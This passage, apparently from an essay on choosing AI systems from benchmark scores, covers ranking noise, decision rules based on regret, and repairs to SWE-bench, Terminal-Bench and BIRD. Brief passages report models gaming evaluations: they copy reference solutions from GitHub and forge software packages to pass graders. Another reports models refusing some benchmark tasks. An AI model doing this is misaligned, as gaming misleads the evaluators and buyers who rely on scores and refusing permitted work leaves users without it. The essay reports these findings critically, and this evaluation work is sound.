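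### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt doesn't claim that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet era extends to language models. Researchers then generally knew what a model had trained on, but language models train on vast amounts of web text, often from private collections, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one hasn't. Uneven preparation can change the ranking, and so can using a model as the judge, because models tend to favour their own answers.

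Combining many tasks into one ranking can also put systems in the wrong order, even when every verdict within a task is equally likely to be flipped. Suppose system A leads B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, so that A is 1 point ahead on average. If 11.65% of verdicts on the first task flip and none on the second do, A's lead on the first shrinks to 7.7 points and B moves ahead overall, although the order on each task is unchanged.

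Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, searched for the mix of label noise that would most disturb each benchmark's ranking. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averaged six varied tasks, the worst mix reversed the order of 54% of all pairs among 100 models. On GLUE, whose nine language tasks are more alike, it reversed 11%. These are extreme cases, because the search could make nearly all of a task's labels random, which amounts to dropping the task. Ordinary answer-key errors would do less damage. But across all seven benchmarks of this type that they tested, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the easier it was to change the overall ranking.

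Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one another instead of averaging their scores. This creates a different problem, which Zhang and Hardt illustrate with nine tasks and three models. The orders below list the models from best to worst.

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

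At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D is added, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9. (The paper prints 17 for A, which gives the same order.) D loses to B on every task, yet adding D puts B ahead of A. Zhang and Hardt found the same effect in HELM, a large benchmark that ranks models by such wins, where adding weaker models could reorder the top fifth. A buyer comparing two models on such a leaderboard should compare their results on the relevant tasks directly, because the overall ranks depend partly on which other models are included.

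### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's remedy for uneven preparation is to train every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. They fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) for each benchmark, using the same procedure each time, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

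They then checked how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of pairs. With fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The initial 0.55 matters to anyone who picks a model using the benchmark closest to their own work, because a second benchmark on the same subject might have ranked the models noticeably differently.

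The improvement is large, though the choice of benchmarks may make it look slightly larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests, so the result may not hold for agents that work over many steps.

The method also measures how good a model could become after training for a task, which is useful to a company planning to fine-tune an open model on its own documents. But a buyer who will use a model without further training needs to know how it performs now, and a model already well prepared for the buyer's kind of work has a real advantage. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside ordinary testing.

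A buyer can seldom fine-tune closed models on a benchmark's training examples before comparing them. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy. Many newer benchmarks also no longer include training examples. The buyer then has only the published rankings, in which some models may have had far more training for the test than others.

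## The case for choosing the top scorer even when the lead is uncertain

A buyer who has only the published rankings still has to choose a system, even when the top two scores are too close to separate. Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty argue that picking the higher scorer is better than choosing by habit or tossing a coin. Much of their argument comes from medicine, where a doctor often has to treat a patient before the evidence is conclusive.

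### Choosing a treatment without a significance test

The health economist Karl Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, called the usual rules of statistical inference "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to decisions about which treatments to fund. He argued that a health service should fund the treatment with the highest average net benefit, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. In his view, uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more information. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a blog post about Claxton's paper, gives the formula for comparing a new treatment with an old one:

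net benefit = K × (gain in effectiveness) − (extra cost)

Here K is the amount the service will pay for one more unit of health.

The post's argument has three premises. The service must choose one of the options now, wrongly adopting a treatment is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and the treatment already in use gets no special protection. Under these premises, a significance test does harm because it keeps the old treatment in place whenever the evidence for the new one is promising but inconclusive. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* describes a trial in which cutting the number of patients made a significant result less likely but hardly changed the conclusion about adoption.

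Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, reaches a similar rule by different reasoning in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). He objects that researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Nothing in the theory of testing justifies that difference. The tests also don't account for how much patients lose from a mistake.

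Manski's example is an early trial of two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir, for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 assigned to standard care alone. The 95% interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher, and the researchers concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski replies that the interval contains many values besides zero, and that zero has no special status. The best estimate was a death rate 5.8 points lower with the drugs, at a time when doctors had no good standard treatment.

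The much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. That doesn't mean doctors were wrong to use them in early 2020, when they had only the first trial to go on. But it shows how much depends on what one believes before seeing the data. Many drugs developed for one disease fail when tried on another, and a doctor who took that into account would have expected a benefit well below 5.8 points.

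Instead of tests, Manski recommends the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s. One way to judge a rule for choosing under this theory is by its regret, which is how far the outcome falls short of what the best option would have achieved. With two options, the regret in a given situation is the probability that the rule picks the worse one, multiplied by the loss from doing so. The chooser doesn't know the true situation, so one approach is to use the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski reports that, with data from a randomised trial, the very simple rule of choosing the treatment with the highest average outcome comes close to this. The equivalent rule for a benchmark is to choose the top scorer.

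### A lead of 72% to 70%

Suppose system A scores 72% and system B 70%, each on a separate set of 500 tasks from the same pool. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500 ) = 0.0287

or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points, so this is an unresolved gap.

Suppose also that the buyer starts with a flat prior, which means treating every possible gap as equally likely before seeing the scores. After seeing them, the buyer's estimate of A's true lead D follows a normal distribution with mean d = 2 and standard deviation s = 2.87. The probability that A is better is

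Φ(d/s) = Φ(0.70) = 0.76

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A buyer who picks A loses nothing if D is positive and loses −D if D is negative. To find the average loss, write D = d + sz, where z is a standard normal variable with density φ, and add up the losses over all z below −d/s:

expected regret of A = ∫ (−d − sz) φ(z) dz = s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

The first term on the right comes from the integral of −zφ(z) up to any point a, which equals φ(a). Substituting the numbers gives a regret of 2.87 × 0.313 − 2 × 0.243, or about 0.4 points. By the same steps, the regret for choosing B is s φ(d/s) + d Φ(d/s), or about 2.4 points.

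The expected regrets of picking A and picking B always differ by d, the observed lead. A buyer who calls the result a tie and tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1.4 points, one point more than a buyer who picks A. A has a 24% chance of being the worse system, but in those cases it is worse by only 1.7 points on average.

The size of the test changes the regrets but not the choice:

| Tasks per system | 95% interval for A's lead | Chance that A is better | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of B |
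|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −15.8 to 19.8 points | 59% | 2.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | −3.6 to 7.6 points | 76% | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.2 to 3.8 points | 99% | under 0.01 points | 2.0 points |

Readers should be suspicious of the top row, where the formula still estimates A's lead at 2 points with only 50 tasks each. This happens because a flat prior makes a true gap of 60 points as likely as a gap of 1. More realistically, a buyer might expect competing systems to differ by about 3 points in either direction. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 shrinks the best estimate of A's lead to 1.0 point for 500 tasks and 0.2 points for 50. A is still the better choice, but the buyer should pay much less for its advantage. The leader of a long table has often been lucky, which is another reason to shrink the estimate. *SOTA or Luck?* studies this "winner's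 curse".

Manski's worst-case measure, which judges a decision rule by its largest average loss across all possible true gaps, doesn't require a prior. Suppose B is already in use and the buyer will switch only if A's lead is statistically significant, which takes about 5.6 points here. The worst case for this buyer is that A is truly 4.7 points better, because the buyer will then keep B 62% of the time and lose 2.9 points on average. A buyer who always picks the top scorer loses at most about 0.5 points on average, so the worst-case loss from waiting for significance is about six times as large.

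### The smallest difference worth caring about

In a 1954 paper, the statistician Robert Bechhofer asked which of several averages is largest, rather than whether they are all equal. He showed how many observations an experimenter needs to get the ranking right with a chosen probability, given differences of a stated size. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) describes the indifference zone, which he introduced for this purpose. The zone is defined by δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. Without it, no fixed amount of testing could guarantee a 95% chance of choosing correctly, because the choice approaches a coin toss as two systems get closer. The guarantee therefore applies only when the best system leads by more than δ.

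When two systems are tested on 500 tasks each and the standard error is 2.87 points, the better system will score higher about 96% of the time if its true lead is 5 points, but only 76% of the time if its true lead is 2. A buyer who doesn't care about differences under 5 points can therefore choose the top scorer with fairly little worry.

Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't apply when other systems are within δ of the best, as several may be at the top of a leaderboard. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, argue that a chooser should instead aim for a high probability of picking a system within a set tolerance of the best. In the example, with a flat prior, there is a 92% chance that A is better than B or at most 2 points worse. With a tolerance of 5 points, the chance is above 99%.

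Both kinds of guarantee treat every miss alike, whether the chosen system falls short by slightly more than δ or by 20 points. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, suggests that businesses may do better to consider the expected opportunity cost of a wrong choice, also called expected regret. Some AI researchers now use regret too. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) tests a method for selecting a language model on a limited budget. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the method's regret was about half that of the best competing method.

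Claxton rejects using significance tests to make the choice. He also rejects using an indifference zone, which treats two options as equivalent when their difference falls within a chosen range. This is consistent with Bechhofer, who uses δ to plan an experiment. A gap as small as δ may not be worth further testing, but it gives the buyer no reason to prefer the lower scorer.

### When the benchmark differs from the buyer's work

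The regret calculation assumes that A's 2-point lead is an unbiased estimate of its lead on the buyer's own tasks, which is a big assumption for a flawed benchmark. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a buyer who always chose the top scorer could have chosen the do-nothing agent for customer service.

A buyer who knows which way the benchmark leans can easily correct for it. Suppose A leads B by 2 points, but A's developer tuned it to the benchmark's answer format, which adds 3 points that A won't have on the buyer's tasks. After the correction, B is ahead by 1 point, and the buyer should choose B. Any bias of more than 2 points in A's favour reverses the choice.

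Doubt about the benchmark doesn't change the choice if the bias is equally likely to favour either system. Suppose the bias is typically about 5 points. Adding it to the sampling error raises the standard deviation from 2.87 to √(2.87² + 5²), or about 5.8 points. The chance that A is better falls to 64%, and A's expected regret rises from 0.4 to 1.4 points. B's rises to 3.4, so A is still the better choice by the same 2 points. A general suspicion that the benchmark is poor is a reason to expect less from A, but a buyer needs some reason to think the flaws helped A more than B before choosing B.

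That answer requires the buyer to say how likely each size of bias is. A buyer who can only put limits on the bias gets less help. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study cases where even unlimited data of the available kind might not reveal the better option. If this problem is severe enough, every rule that minimises worst-case regret sometimes picks at random. A buyer who instead wants the best worst-case outcome may as well ignore the data. Manski's support for the top scorer therefore depends on having something like a randomised trial on the right kind of patients, and few benchmarks match a buyer's own work that closely.

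### Unequal losses, prices and switching costs

The example also assumes that a lost point does the same harm whichever system the buyer wrongly picks. A contractor who owes a penalty when service gets worse, but earns no bonus when it improves, has good reason to be wary of replacing B with A. Still, B would become the better choice only if a point lost by wrongly picking A did nearly six times as much harm as a point lost by wrongly picking B.

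Insisting on statistical significance means treating wrongly adopting a new option as much worse than wrongly refusing it. In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024) considers a chooser who cares only about being right, not about how much is gained. If L₁ is the loss from wrongly adopting and L₂ the loss from wrongly refusing, this person should adopt when the probability that the new option is better exceeds L₁ / (L₁ + L₂). With a flat prior, the usual 5% test amounts to requiring a probability of 97.5%, which makes sense only if wrongly adopting is 39 times as bad as wrongly refusing.

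Gelman thinks the loss should depend on the actual costs and benefits, and illustrates this with a company that is considering an innovation costing $10,000. The company has an unbiased estimate of the benefit, with standard error s. With a flat prior it should go ahead whenever the estimate exceeds $10,000, however large s is. If its prior for the benefit is instead centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000, the threshold becomes

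$10,000 × ( 1 + (s / $100,000)² )

This comes to $10,100 when s is $10,000, and $20,000 when s is $100,000. A company that waits for an estimate two standard errors above zero would need $20,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second. If s were only $1,000, the same company would be too lax, because it would approve an innovation with an estimated benefit of $3,000 and lose about $7,000.

A price difference between two AI systems works the same way. If each solved task is worth $5 to the buyer, A's 2-point lead is worth 10 cents per task. If A also costs 15 cents more per task, B is the better buy by 5 cents on average, and there is about a 64% chance that it is truly the better buy. With the more sceptical prior from earlier, A's lead is worth only about 5 cents, so a smaller price difference would reverse the choice. The buyer can treat speed the same way by putting a price on delay.

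Manski makes a related point about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Trials have usually treated strokes as the primary outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one, but bleeding can matter a great deal to the patient. He would put a value on each combination of stroke and bleeding and compare treatments by their average value. Comparing AI systems only on success rates is the same mistake if one system's failed runs leave a task undone and the other's delete customer records.

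A mistake twice as large may also do more than twice the harm. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) therefore minimises average squared regret, and finds that dividing people between two treatments can be best. In the 72-versus-70 example with a flat prior, this approach would send about 90% of the buyer's tasks to A and 10% to B. Running two systems has its own costs, though, which could easily outweigh the benefit.

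Claxton's premise that the current treatment deserves no special status does not hold when switching is expensive. Suppose B is already in use, the two systems cost the same to run, and moving to A would cost $4,000 in prompt work and testing. With 10,000 tasks a month at $5 per solved task, A's lead is worth an estimated $1,000 a month, so the company would recover the cost of moving in four months. A company that expects to replace its model again within three months should stay with B.

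Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) made a similar qualification in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, written to advise NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service. Adopting a treatment can involve spending on training or equipment that the service cannot get back. When it does, the treatment should be expected to give good value, but that alone is not enough to justify approval. If new evidence, a price cut or a rival treatment is likely to arrive soon, it may be better to wait. This applies at least as strongly to a company choosing an AI model, because new models and prices appear every few months.

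### What an interval adds to the choice

Supporters of intervals can accept most of this argument and still find the interval useful. A buyer who wants to choose B for its privacy terms needs to know how much performance they might lose. In the 72-versus-70 example, the best estimate of the loss is 2 points and the top of the interval is 7.6, so a loss of more than 7.6 points is unlikely. If the systems got the same scores on 5,000 tasks each, the top of the interval would fall to 3.8 points. A's lead would then be statistically significant, but the buyer would have less reason to fear a large loss from choosing B. If the whole interval covers only differences too small to matter, the buyer can decide on price or privacy alone.

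Intervals can also help a buyer decide which systems to consider. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical prediction models, argues that significance tests often help identify reasonable candidates, while the final choice between them depends on expected benefit. A buyer can likewise take candidates from the BIRD report's shortlist and choose between them by expected benefit. By the adjusted rates, OmniSQL-7B correctly answers about 4.5 fewer questions per 100 than the leader, CHASE-SQL with Gemini. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the buyer, OmniSQL-7B is the better choice only if it saves more than 0.9 cents per question.

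## The case for repairing or dropping a flawed benchmark

Intervals, rankings and expected regret are all calculated from the grader's verdicts. But OpenAI and the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, have acted on the view that a benchmark should be repaired or dropped when enough of its verdicts are wrong. If a model passed a task because it saw the answer in training, no formula can remove that pass unless someone has identified it.

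### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is itself a repaired version of SWE-bench, which asked models to fix reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects and graded them with tests taken from the developers' own fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%, though the new set also had a larger share of easy tasks.

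On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

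They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail missing from the task description. One task requires a tool to read Python type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One describes a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

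The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI checked, which it chose because o3 found them hard. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may include more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If a system could pass those 82 tasks only through luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score about 84%. The leader scored less than 3 points below that, a gap within the sampling margin for 500 tasks.

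Some models did have prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

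In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 could see the answers while it questioned the models, although a judge model checked that it didn't reveal too much. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. The audit therefore shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models reproduce SWE-bench fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark.

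### What auditors found in the replacement

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks, because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

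The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By either count, the new score exceeds the share of tasks that were sound, so systems must have passed some of the broken ones. Part of the reason is that weak tests accept incomplete solutions. Copying also inflated scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Without access to GitHub, it passed only 237 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

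Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, editing 391 tasks and discarding 89. In the last round of audits, AI reviewers flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flags were right, about two hours per task. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the task had to solve it from the new text alone. The team also cut off internet access and graded every solution in a fresh environment, because some agents had forged software packages they couldn't download.

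On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%. The repair removed the doubt about whether the tasks were solvable, but the strongest systems are nearly tied on the repaired test. It is more useful for choosing a cheaper model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also offer a harder subset of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it still can't separate the top four systems.

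### How repairs changed Terminal-Bench

Before releasing version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, its makers had people review the tasks, ran AI-assisted checks and tried to cheat the graders. Within months, users had more than 50 reports of faulty tasks open. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 on 6 May, with fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. The faults were of three kinds:

- **External dependencies:** a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the task was written.
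- **Resource mismatches:** the time, memory or other limits were too tight for a correct solution to finish reliably.
- **Misspecification:** the instructions and the tests disagreed.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, count 12 tasks with the first fault, 8 with the second and 16 with the third, including some with more than one. (The release announcement counts only nine with changed dependencies.)

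They ran 19 agents on both versions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. Scores changed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained the most, rising 12.1 points and three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain, as with OSWorld's broken tasks.

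A few flawed tasks caused most of the distortion in the scores. Five tasks that agents had passed at most 15% of the time rose above 50% after the repairs, and these gains alone added about 3.4 points to the average score. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was on overfull-hbox, where a faulty setup had made the grader accept wrong output.

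Hardt's argument about rankings holds up fairly well here, because the flawed version put the agents in roughly the right order. But that version ranked one leading system several places too low, and a buyer choosing between agents ranked next to each other on the old leaderboard could have chosen differently using the new one.

Careful maintainers also disagree about how to repair a task. When instructions and tests conflict, Buchanan and colleagues more often change the tests to accept any correct solution, because adding the missing requirement to the instructions gives away part of the answer. Dan and colleagues rewrite the instructions and leave the tests alone, because they think weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. If the fault is in the test, they discard the task. Both policies are defensible, but they could produce different scores from the same original benchmark.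 SWE-Bench Pro already has a second repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which another team refined 102 tasks.

### Version numbers that show which scores are comparable

After version 2.1, the makers of Terminal-Bench decided to keep updating it indefinitely. Terminal-Bench introduced a numbering system with version 4.0, borrowed from software, that tells users what to do with existing results:

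| Part of the version number that rises | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | The tasks, or the prompts, tools or computing resources that agents get | Rerun the agents |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The grader | Regrade the saved work |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation and upkeep that shouldn't affect results | Reuse the scores |

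Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning, and it is possible because the benchmark saves the files each agent produces and grades them separately. For a buyer, the first number in the benchmark's version matters most, because scores from version 3 and version 4 come from different tests, even if the leaderboard looks the same.

Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. It dropped two because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused to attempt them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing easy tasks lowers scores without any change in ability. A system that solved 25 of 74 tasks would drop from 33.8% to 31.9% if two of the tasks it solved were removed. Removing tasks that models refuse makes scores a better measure of ability, but it also hides refusals that matter to a buyer whose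 own work triggers them.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Version numbers help only if the maintainers also disclose what they found. Jatin Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every published score and report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which requirements the tests assume but the instructions leave out
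- what the maintainers did to limit leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if it has one.

Much of this overlaps with the reporting items in Zhu and colleagues' checklist, but Ganhotra wants the information to appear alongside the score in launch announcements and sales material. He would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe what the test contained, so a buyer can't use the figure to compare suppliers.

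Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without saying which tasks were broken. With a list of the broken tasks, anyone who had task-by-task results could leave out the 82 or so of them in SWE-bench Verified and recalculate every score on the other 418.

But an audit trail covers only the faults someone has found. In 2024 OpenAI published its reviewers' labels for SWE-bench, the instructions they followed and the share of tasks they rejected, and warned that models had probably trained on the tasks. That was a better trail than most benchmarks have, but the 500 tasks that passed the review still included at least 82 bad ones. The trail has to be updated as people find new faults, so a buyer should check its date.

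### What repair and replacement cost the buyer

A buyer can rarely repair a benchmark. Even after the faulty tasks are identified, someone has to rewrite them, check the new versions and rerun every system of interest. Dropping the benchmark is easier, but the buyer then needs other evidence. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but didn't name an existing one to use in the meantime. Another option is to keep the results available with a warning, as Epoch AI did when it labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

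Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, object to the habit of replacing a benchmark once the top scores bunch together. Some faults appear only when agents are good enough to reach them, so a replacement brings its own undiscovered faults just as the old benchmark's have been found. In CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code, they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20 after scores had neared the ceiling.

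The repaired benchmark has 39 tasks. Its best agent scores 100% and the next four tie at 97.4%, but the benchmark can still help a buyer choose a scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Agents with similar scores also differed in cost and in consistency between runs.

New benchmarks can look less flawed than they are, particularly when their makers run the comparison. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE. In that audit, SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while the rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. The audit covered 30 tasks from each benchmark and used an AI model as the judge. OpenAI's later audit supports the broad criticism of SWE-Bench Pro, but not the near-perfect figures for DeepSWE.

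Accurate grading wouldn't make DeepSWE's tasks resemble a buyer's work, either. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Dan Luu looked at the four DeepSWE tasks in Rust, a language he often uses, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got different results. Only one was even vaguely like anything he had done in the past year. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE by 67% to 54%, but Senior SWE-Bench, which is also new, ranks Opus 4.8 above the newer GPT-5.6. Someone who replaces SWE-bench with a newer test could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they pick. Senior SWE-Bench also arbitrarily denies its "tasteful solve" label to any solution at least twice as long as the reference.

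Keeping tasks secret protects them from memorisation but makes outside audits harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, so a buyer has to trust its makers about most of the test.

Revising a benchmark also means that older scores can't be compared directly with new ones. In Terminal-Bench's launch figures for version 3.0, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0, because the new tasks are much harder. The ranking changes too, with Grok 4.5 falling from second to fourth among the six systems shown on both versions.

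Independent testers have to keep up with each change to a benchmark. Vals AI has archived its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard, last updated on 4 June 2026, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, last updated on 1 October. A buyer comparing an older, cheaper model with a new release may find no version on which both have scores. The buyer could run the missing test, since the tasks are public, but a full run of version 3.0 cost thousands of dollars for some systems.

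## Whether a correction for known flaws recovers the true scores and order

If nobody has repaired a benchmark, a buyer can still try to correct its published scores by calculation. BIRD is a good test of this because Zhu and colleagues published a correction formula for it in 2025, and in early 2026 researchers repaired a sample of its questions and ran 16 agents on the original and repaired versions.

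### Two readings of the same error rate

The formula converts a published score p₀ into e + (1 − 2e)p₀, where e is the answer-key error rate, 11.65%. This lowers the leader's score from 74.9% to 69.1%. The interval around the corrected score reflects only the limited number of questions, not uncertainty about e or the formula.

Doubt about e turns out to matter little. The 11.65% corresponds to 58 wrong reference queries among 498, so it has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Including that margin gives the leader's adjusted score an interval of ±2.2 points, almost the same as the published ±2.3. (The published margin was slightly too wide to begin with, because the formula shrinks the chance variation in p₀ as well as the score.)

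The choice of formula matters far more. The BIRD formula assumes that 11.65% of recorded passes and 11.65% of recorded failures are wrong. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of correct answers and 11.65% of incorrect ones, the leader's score becomes 82.5%. Medical testing shows why the two assumptions differ. The share of a test's positive results that are wrong depends on how common the illness is, even if the test itself doesn't change. Suppose a test gives the wrong result for 10% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If 20 people in 1,000 are ill, the test finds 18 of them but also flags 98 healthy people, so 84% of its positive results are wrong. If 500 in 1,000 are ill, only 10% of its positive results are wrong.

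In the same way, the share of wrong verdicts among a system's recorded passes depends on how good the system is. It is therefore hard to defend using one such share for every system on a leaderboard. Epidemiologists start from the other kind of error rate. Let q₁ be the share of solved tasks that the grader passes, q₀ the share of unsolved tasks that it fails, and θ the system's true success rate. The published score should then be

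p₀ = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p₀ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this estimator and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). If the grader has the same error rate e on solved and unsolved tasks, the estimator reduces to (p₀ − e) / (1 − 2e), the formula that gave the 82.5%.

The 95% interval around that figure runs from 79.6% to 85.3%, more than 8 points above the BIRD formula's interval of 66.8% to 71.4%. Allowing for uncertainty about e widens the first interval to between 78.8% and 86.2%, which still leaves a gap of more than 7 points. For scores above 50%, the two formulas correct in opposite directions, so their results differ more when the error rate is higher.

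This comparison and the table below are new calculations from Zhu and colleagues' published scores, not results from their paper. The table adds a third version, in which wrong references cause only false failures.

| What the 11.65% is taken to mean | Leader (published 74.9%) | T5-Base (published 6.3%) | Do-nothing agent (published 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded passes, and of recorded failures, that are wrong (BIRD formula) | 69.1% | 16.5% | 11.7% |
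| Share of solved tasks, and of unsolved tasks, that the grader gets wrong | 82.5% | −7.0% | −15.2% |
| Share of solved tasks that the grader fails, with no false passes | 84.8% | 7.1% | 0% |

The lowest-scoring systems are the best place to check these assumptions. The BIRD formula raises T5-Base's score from 6.3% to an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%. For this to be right, T5-Base must have answered about 250 questions correctly, and the grader must have rejected two-thirds of those answers. That is hard to believe of such a weak system. The problem is clearer with the do-nothing agent, which writes no queries but gets a corrected score of nearly 12%.

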